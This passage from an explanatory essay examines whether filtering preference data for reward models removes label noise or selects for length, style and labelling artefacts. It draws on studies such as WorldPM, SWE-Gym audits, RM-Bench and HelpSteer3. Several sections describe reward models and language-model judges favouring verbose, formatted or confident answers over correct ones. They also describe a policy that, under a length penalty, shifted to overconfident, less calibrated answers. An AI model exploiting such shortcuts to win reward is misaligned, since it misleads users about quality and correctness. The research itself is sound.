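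The results from training on separate tenths of Anthropic's data therefore don't show that the disputed labels were wrong. (The same problem affects *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), which finds that pairs with a low loss train better reward models. A pair's loss is low when the model's ranking already matches the label.) GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence because they came from a separate model, but GPT-4 and the reward models may share preferences that people don't. Adding reward models to a committee doesn't solve this. If eight models each made independent mistakes on 20% of pairs, they would all be wrong together about three times in a million, but models trained on similar data can easily make the same mistakes.

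New human judgements provide a check that doesn't depend on reward models. Yeh and colleagues sorted pairs into four groups by how many of the eight reward models agreed with the original label, then had three annotators relabel 40 pairs from each group. The annotators could also call both responses good or both bad. They agreed with the original label more often when more reward models did, so the models' agreement with a label carries information about human preferences.

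Yeh and colleagues then studied the pairs on which all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label. They attributed 64% of these pairs to clear mistakes by the original annotators. All eight models disagreed with the label on only 7.1% of the dataset, so clear mistakes of this kind make up at most about 4.6% of it. The other pairs probably contain mistakes too, but the relabelling doesn't show that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

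The committee disagreed with 39% of the harmlessness labels and 21% of the helpfulness labels. In many of the harmlessness pairs, the new annotators called both responses bad. The original form had forced annotators to choose one, and a reward model can't record a tie either, so neither choice is necessarily a mistake.

### An experiment with several filtering levels

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, ran a test close to the one described above. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, used it to measure the reward gap on every pair, and kept the 40% to 100% of pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained new reward models on these subsets and on random subsets of the same sizes, and used each new reward model to train a language model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the language model's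 response to the dataset's preferred response.

| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept in best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Filtering beat random selection for all three models and at nearly every size, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the gain. Lin and colleagues put the best share to keep at 50% to 60%, and performance tended to fall when less was kept. They suggest that the remaining pairs teach a relatively simple kind of preference.

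The results are harder to interpret than the predictions for approved answers, because the filter used only the size of the gap, not its direction. A mislabelled pair could stay in the data if the reward model scored the recorded loser much higher than the winner. The filter mainly removed close pairs, on which GPT-4's repeated judgements were also less consistent.

Removing close pairs can still reduce noise, since their labels are nearly arbitrary. In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, the four tenths of the data with the lowest gaps produced reward models that were no better than guessing. Discarding 40% to 50% of Anthropic's pairs could therefore help even if far fewer than 40% of the labels are outright mistakes. (The two studies ordered the pairs differently, so this comparison is only rough.)

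However, the filtered reward models were about as accurate on held-out pairs as those trained on random subsets. The held-out labels come from the same dataset and contain similar noise, which could hide an improvement from training on cleaner labels.

### Filtering votes from Quora and Stack Exchange

If filtering helps by removing wrong labels, it should help noisy data more than clean data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared data from two public forums of very different quality. They built preference pairs from forum answers, counting the answer with more net votes as the winner, and trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on 800,000 pairs from each forum. They also scored the pairs with an existing reward model of 72 billion parameters, dropped those in which the winner by votes had the lower score, and trained again.

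| Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Chatbot Arena preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 66.1% | 60.2% |
| Quora, filtered | 85.4% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 62.2% |
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 76.7% | 62.8% |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 84.9% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

Filtering barely improved the Stack Exchange data, but it made the Quora data about as useful. The researchers suggest that Stack Exchange's stricter quality control had already made its votes more reliable. Using two reward models together to filter a larger set of two million Stack Exchange pairs didn't help much either. RewardBench accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.7%, though accuracy on questions with checkable answers rose from 63.2% to 65.5%.

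This pattern fits noise reduction well. Another experiment in *WorldPM* fits it too. The researchers sorted the Stack Exchange pairs by reward gap and trained a separate model on each group:

| Reward gap between recorded winner and loser | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 2.8 to 10 | 85.4% |
| 1.6 to 2.8 | 85.7% |
| 0.7 to 1.6 | 84.3% |
| 0 to 0.7 | 84.5% |
| −1.6 to 0 | 20.3% |
| −10 to −1.6 | 15.8% |

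When the gap was above zero, its size made almost no difference. If the exact score helped choose better training pairs, the groups with larger gaps should have produced clearly better models. Only the direction of the gap seems to matter here.

But the Quora gain could instead have come from the new model learning the larger model's preferences. Even if Quora's votes had been random, filtering would have left only pairs labelled the way the larger model would label them. That model scored 91.9% on RewardBench, so training on data that matched its preferences should lead to a high score there. In that case, Stack Exchange would gain little because training on its votes already led to similar preferences.

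Wang and colleagues argue against treating the discarded pairs as noise. A model trained on pairs with negative gaps scored almost as far below chance as the other models scored above it. They conclude that these pairs teach opposite preferences just as effectively, and that apparent contradictions reflect genuine human preferences. This could be right, but random labels would produce the same result, because the filter discards every label that contradicts the larger model. In either case, their warning still applies that filtering teaches a new model the filter's own preferences.

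### Coding tasks with faulty tests

The strongest evidence that correcting labels improves training comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), although the study didn't use a reward model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. Each task describes a problem to a coding agent (a language model that can edit and run code), which earns a reward only if its fix passes hidden tests.

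SWE-Gym checked that the original developers' fix passed these tests, but not that other correct fixes would. In one task, the agent had to add a warning. The description didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two copied the original sentence and passed, and four failed only because of the wording.

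The researchers had Claude and GPT models look for requirements like this. To confirm an error, the models had to write a reasonable alternative fix, run the tests, and show that the tests rejected it. Of the 2,001 tasks the models judged, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix.

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves because they assume the tasks are too hard. In a sample of 512 of the original tasks, 74% of those the base model failed in all eight attempts had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping tasks the model never solves therefore mostly removes label errors.

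The audit avoids some of the circularity because it relies on running code, although language models still judged whether an alternative fix was reasonable. Separate human labels showed a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. When the researchers added the missing requirement to a task's description, the base model solved the task in about two more of its eight attempts on average. It did not improve on tasks whose descriptions were unchanged.

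Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three training runs per set. The table gives the percentage of new tasks each version solved.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
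| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Training on the audited tasks produced an average gain 2.5 points larger than training on the original ones, a difference of nearly three standard errors based on the variation between runs. The two sets were the same size and of similar difficulty. The audit may have helped both by removing misleading rewards and by replacing impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

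Replacing the never-solved tasks didn't help, even though most of them had faulty tests. The researchers used GRPO, in which the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved did affect training, but the researchers kept those. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the model learns from every example, including wrongly approved ones.

Tests can also accept wrong fixes, which is closer to the case of approved answers. At least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong. The extra tests caught about a quarter of these but didn't detectably change performance on new tasks. This is weak evidence against noise reduction as the source of the gains, because most of the wrong fixes still earned a reward and the final benchmarks may accept similar mistakes.

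### Taste or error?

Much disagreement between annotators reflects differences in taste rather than error, and some of it is only about whether one response is better at all. In a small check for *RRHF* (2023), pairs of workers gave the same label on 57.7% of comparisons and contradicted each other on only 15.6%. In the remaining 26.7%, presumably one worker chose a winner and the other chose a tie.

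Yeh and colleagues examined why their own three annotators disagreed. They attributed only 2% of the cases to clear mistakes, 37% to different thresholds for calling a response good, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to subjective questions. Mistakes were common only where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label.

Filtering out disputed pairs can help even when people disagree because of taste rather than error. Huang, Zong and colleagues argue in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that treating disputed pairs like unanimous ones makes models overfit to inconsistent labels. If 55% of people prefer one response, a single label records it as the winner without showing how close the vote was. Dropping such pairs could also remove a minority's preferences from the data.

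Relabelling the discarded items would help to tell error from taste. A developer who had kept 500 of 1,000 approved answers could mix the two halves together and show them to new annotators who didn't know which half each answer came from. The annotators would first approve or reject each answer, then compare kept answers with discarded ones. With accurate annotators, the numbers from the earlier example predict these results:

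| Result of relabelling | 100 wrong approvals, perfectly detected | No wrong approvals, finer discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded answers that annotators reject | 20% | 0% |
| Kept answer wins, all comparisons | 58% | 61% |
| Kept answer wins, after removing rejected answers | 50% | 61% |

The comparisons alone would hardly separate the explanations, since 58% and 61% are so close. Once the rejected answers are removed, the noise-reduction explanation predicts an even split. By Lee's rule of thumb, about 200 comparisons with a clear winner would distinguish 61% from 50%.

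The developer could check for differences in taste by asking the original annotators to judge some of the answers again without seeing their earlier verdicts. People are more likely to correct an oversight than to change a stable preference.

A final training run could directly test whether removing mistakes accounts for all of the gains. The developer would restore the discarded answers that the new annotators had approved, leaving out only the 100 mistakes. If it does, a model trained on these 900 answers should do at least as well as one trained on the 500 highest-scoring answers.

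## Do the gains come from length, style or the way labels were collected?

Relabelling could show that annotators prefer the kept answers to the discarded ones even after the developer has removed every mistake, but it would not show why. If the reward model and the annotators both favour long answers, annotators could prefer the kept half even if its advice is no better. This is the label-artefact explanation, and equal labels make it especially hard to rule out.

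### Why surface features matter more in ties

Suppose a reward model's score depends partly on quality and partly on length. The reward gap between two answers is then

$$d = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta \ell$$

where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta \ell$ are the differences in quality and length, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights the model has learned. If the two differences are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the chance that the better answer scores higher is

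$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan k$$

where $k$ is the typical size of the quality term divided by that of the length term.

If the quality term in a reward model's score is twice as large as the length term on ordinary pairs, the better answer scores higher 85% of the time and the longer answer scores higher 65% of the time. On tied pairs, annotators saw no difference in substance. If quality differences on those pairs are a tenth as large and length differences are unchanged, the same model scores the better answer higher only 56% of the time and the longer answer higher 94% of the time.

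*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites Singhal and colleagues (2024), who observed that reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not they are helpful. Features other than length can also decide ties. The 2026 paper counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measures how many of a response's words come from the prompt.

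### Polished answers with a mistake in them

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests whether reward models prefer a correct answer to a wrong one with better presentation. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 54% of people would choose this longer wrong answer over the correct one.

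The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on general chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. For most prompts, the same language model wrote the correct and incorrect responses, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the stronger model's writing. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, the same style in the Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the Hard ones.

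The table includes two newer reward models from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Both were trained from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one on English-language comparisons about general, scientific and coding tasks, and the other on comparisons in 13 other languages.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
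| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, English | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% |

The Skywork model had the best overall score in 2024, yet it did slightly worse than guessing on the Hard comparisons. It scored only 28.4% on the Hard mathematics comparisons and 30.7% on the Hard code comparisons. The newer models do much better, but style still affects them. The English HelpSteer3 model chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but 59.8% of the time when only the wrong answer was detailed. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

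In these comparisons, a preference for style has to outweigh a factual error or a failed solution to change which answer the reward model ranks higher. Tied answers may not differ in this way, so a much weaker preference for style could decide their order.

### Right verdicts for superficial reasons

A generative reward model explains its verdict, so researchers can check whether it relied on style. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving two sets of advertisements. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same winner as a human expert, but cited the winner's emojis and clear labels. It gave none of the expert's four reasons, such as the losing response's failure to name the product or stay within 100 characters. The larger o3 made the same choice and gave three of the four reasons.

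*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model to separate substance from style before it picks the better of two responses. The model lists the differences between the responses and labels each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as extra length. It then turns the material differences into criteria and judges both responses against them.

The researchers also trained a version that was rewarded only for choosing the right winner. Its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench. The share of its verdicts that were correct but unsupported by the reference evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. Preference training can therefore raise accuracy on one benchmark while increasing reliance on shortcuts.

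The full method rewards the model only when it chooses the right winner, and the reward's size depends on how well the model's stated differences match the reference evidence. This reduced the share of unsupported correct verdicts to 5.1%. Some of that reduction is expected because training directly rewarded matching the evidence, which a larger language model had written. The rise in RM-Bench accuracy to 76.1% is more independent evidence, though that score is still below the 82.4% of the much larger multilingual HelpSteer3 model and the 87.1% that Wang, Liu and colleagues report for their own method.

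### Some reward models prefer shorter answers

SOLAR's scores in the table show the opposite pattern, which suggests that it gives plainer answers higher scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in several newer reward models. They used school mathematics problems for which a language model had written a correct solution of about 171 words on average and an incorrect one of about 184. They then had the language model expand the correct solution to about 477 words and tested whether a reward model still scored it above the incorrect one.

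An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on the original solutions, but it chose the correct one at a high rate when that solution was made longer. Several newer models became less likely to choose the correct solution when it was made verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and may have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models gave longer mathematical answers lower scores.

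A developer therefore can't assume that a filter favours long answers, and a filter that doesn't may still have other biases. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. The reward models were sensitive, too, to how closely an answer resembled particular language models' writing styles. If several language models wrote the 1,000 approved answers, a filter might mostly select one model's answers.

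### Artefacts of the labelling procedure

When a form has no tie option, annotators who see no difference between two answers may not choose at random. If they choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model scores that answer $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. The model therefore learns to score longer answers higher, even though the annotators may have no strong opinion about length.

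HelpSteer3's form has no tie option, and its preferred responses are longer in every part of the dataset, by 8.7% for general prompts, 10.6% for science and 19.4% for code, but only 3.6% for the multilingual part. This pattern is consistent with the English reward model's greater sensitivity to length, though some of the longer responses were presumably better.

The annotators' instructions matter too. Wang and colleagues told the code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgements scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons and 52.2% on the Hard ones. The model had learned the criteria Wang and colleagues set, but RM-Bench grades code only on correctness.

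The number of ties can depend on who collects the labels. The English annotators' judgements clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those of the multilingual annotators, who were managed by a different company, clustered around zero, meaning no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

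Presentation order had little effect overall. On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3, where negative scores mean the annotator preferred the first response, the average was −0.003. The average for code was −0.128, which is small but about six standard errors from zero. Annotators may have favoured the first response, or stronger language models may have written it more often. A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't learn to favour the first position directly, but it could learn to favour the style of a language model whose responses usually came first.

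Turning ratings into pairs can also create preferences that nobody expressed. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. Two responses about Ninette de Valois both described her as a ballet dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. Both scored 8.5, but a version of the dataset for preference training labels one as preferred to the other. The most visible difference is that the response labelled as preferred ends with "Confidence: 95%".

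When conversion software breaks a tie between two responses, DPO treats the result as a real preference. At the start of training, when the gap between the responses' implicit rewards is zero, DPO pushes them apart with half the maximum gradient weight. If the software breaks ties at random, the effects mostly cancel across many pairs. A consistent rule could be worse, for example if the software always prefers the first response on a list that starts with one particular language model.

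Test sets can contain such artefacts too. Wang and colleagues report that in RewardBench's mathematics section, correct answers appeared inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, while rejected ones followed the heading "# Answer". A reward model could choose the right response every time just by detecting the box. GPT-4 also decided the winners for some of the harder chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The improvement in WorldPM's RewardBench score after filtering is therefore weaker evidence than an equal improvement on a test without these artefacts.

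### When the judge has the same preferences

Language models often judge the final answers in filtering experiments. If the judge and the reward model both favour longer answers, selecting for length will look like an improvement in quality.

In the earlier example of scores that follow length more closely than quality, keeping the top half raised average quality by 0.20 standard deviations and average length by 0.40. A judge that gives length half as much weight as quality would record a gain of $0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.40$, twice the real one. If the scores had no relationship to quality at all, the judge would still record a gain of 0.20. (These figures assume that the trained model fully reproduces the differences in its data.)

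The HelpSteer3 results show how much style can change. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train Llama 3.3 by reinforcement learning, then tested it on Arena Hard, where a language model judges the answers.

| Reward model used in training | Arena Hard | Characters per answer | Headings per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 3,020 | 0.6 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 69.8 | 2,946 | 1.3 |
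| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 80.7 | 3,557 | 2.5 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 87.0 | 10,203 | 9.0 |

The English reward model led to the best score, but it also made answers more than three times as long. Length can't explain all of the gains, because the multilingual model improved the score while making answers slightly shorter, and the Nemotron model gained 18.3 points with only 18% more text. We can't tell from the judge's verdicts how much of the last 6.3 points came from better content.

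Some evaluations adjust for length by estimating what the win rate would be if the compared answers were equally long. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train a Qwen model on preferences from several sources. They reported win rates with and without this adjustment on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with an automatic judge. The table shows the gains over the original model, in percentage points.

| Source of preferences | Ordinary gain | Length-controlled gain |
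|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| RubricRM | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 8 billion parameters | 13.6 | 6.3 |
| UltraFeedback labels | 0.2 | 2.5 |

For all three reward models, less than half of the ordinary gain remained after the adjustment. RIGHTDIFF kept the largest gain, but it kept about the same proportion of its ordinary gain as Skywork did, so this test doesn't support the claim that RIGHTDIFF's method is unusually resistant to length bias. The adjustment also doesn't correct for the judge's other preferences, such as for headings or a confident tone.

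### Controls for length

One way to control for length is to sort the 1,000 approved answers into bands of similar length and keep the top-scoring half of each band. The answers kept would then be about as long on average as those in a random subset, so any remaining gain would have to come from something other than length.

Another check is to filter by length alone, keeping the longest 500 answers, or the shortest 500 if the reward model scores short ones higher. If this works as well as filtering with the reward model, the developer has little evidence that the model detects anything subtler than length.

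The table shows how much each of these filters would change average quality, in standard deviations, if it kept half the answers. As before, the scores correlate at 0.25 with quality and 0.5 with length.

| Correlation between length and quality | Reward model | Reward model, length matched | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

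In the first row, matching removes irrelevant variation and slightly improves the filter. In the last row, the scores are related to quality only through length, so matching eliminates the gain. In the middle row, the reward model detects something besides length, but filtering by length alone works just as well. A developer would need both controls to see this.

Published filtering studies rarely seem to use either control. Schumann and Riezler came close by comparing against the shortest correct solution, but they did not train a model on the chosen solutions.

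A control for length also has to work among answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the effect. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt would still be selecting for shorter answers.

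Fein and colleagues instead removed length from $h$, the list of numbers that the final layer turns into a score. They averaged the difference in $h$ between verbose and concise correct solutions, scaled it to a vector $p$ of length 1, and subtracted that direction:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The method significantly reduced length bias without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. When Lamparth and colleagues later used it to choose the best of several answers, it improved results for four of five reward models.

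### When length is part of quality

A longer answer can be better because of what the extra words contain. If one answer about the wine-stained carpet adds a warning that bleach damages wool, it will be longer and safer. Matching on length could prevent the filter from choosing that answer over the shorter one. The middle row of the table would then understate the reward model's usefulness, because matching would have removed a real difference in quality.

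Wang and colleagues make a similar case for the long answers that their English reward model encouraged. When a user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the trained model also explained the notation and how to play the tune. A beginner might value the explanation, and an experienced musician could skip it. Headings can help a reader find the relevant part.

Penalising length can do harm. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and that confidence became a worse guide to their correctness. The same training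 without the penalty didn't change factual accuracy.

The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because suppressing one feature shifted the pressure of training to another. Length matching could have a similar effect on a filter. Once length can't affect the choice, features such as a confident tone have more influence on which answers remain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere using scores on a fixed set of responses alone, so the developer also has to examine the answers that the trained model writes.

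When a prompt has a correct answer, scoring by correctness avoids the problem. For other prompts, experts could judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, but they would still see which were longer. Length would influence them less if they listed errors and missing information instead of choosing a favourite. An editor could also rewrite both answers to the same length without changing their content. RM-Bench uses a language model to produce its different styles, but answers in the same style still differ in length. In its chat section, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a reward model can do better there by scoring shorter answers higher.
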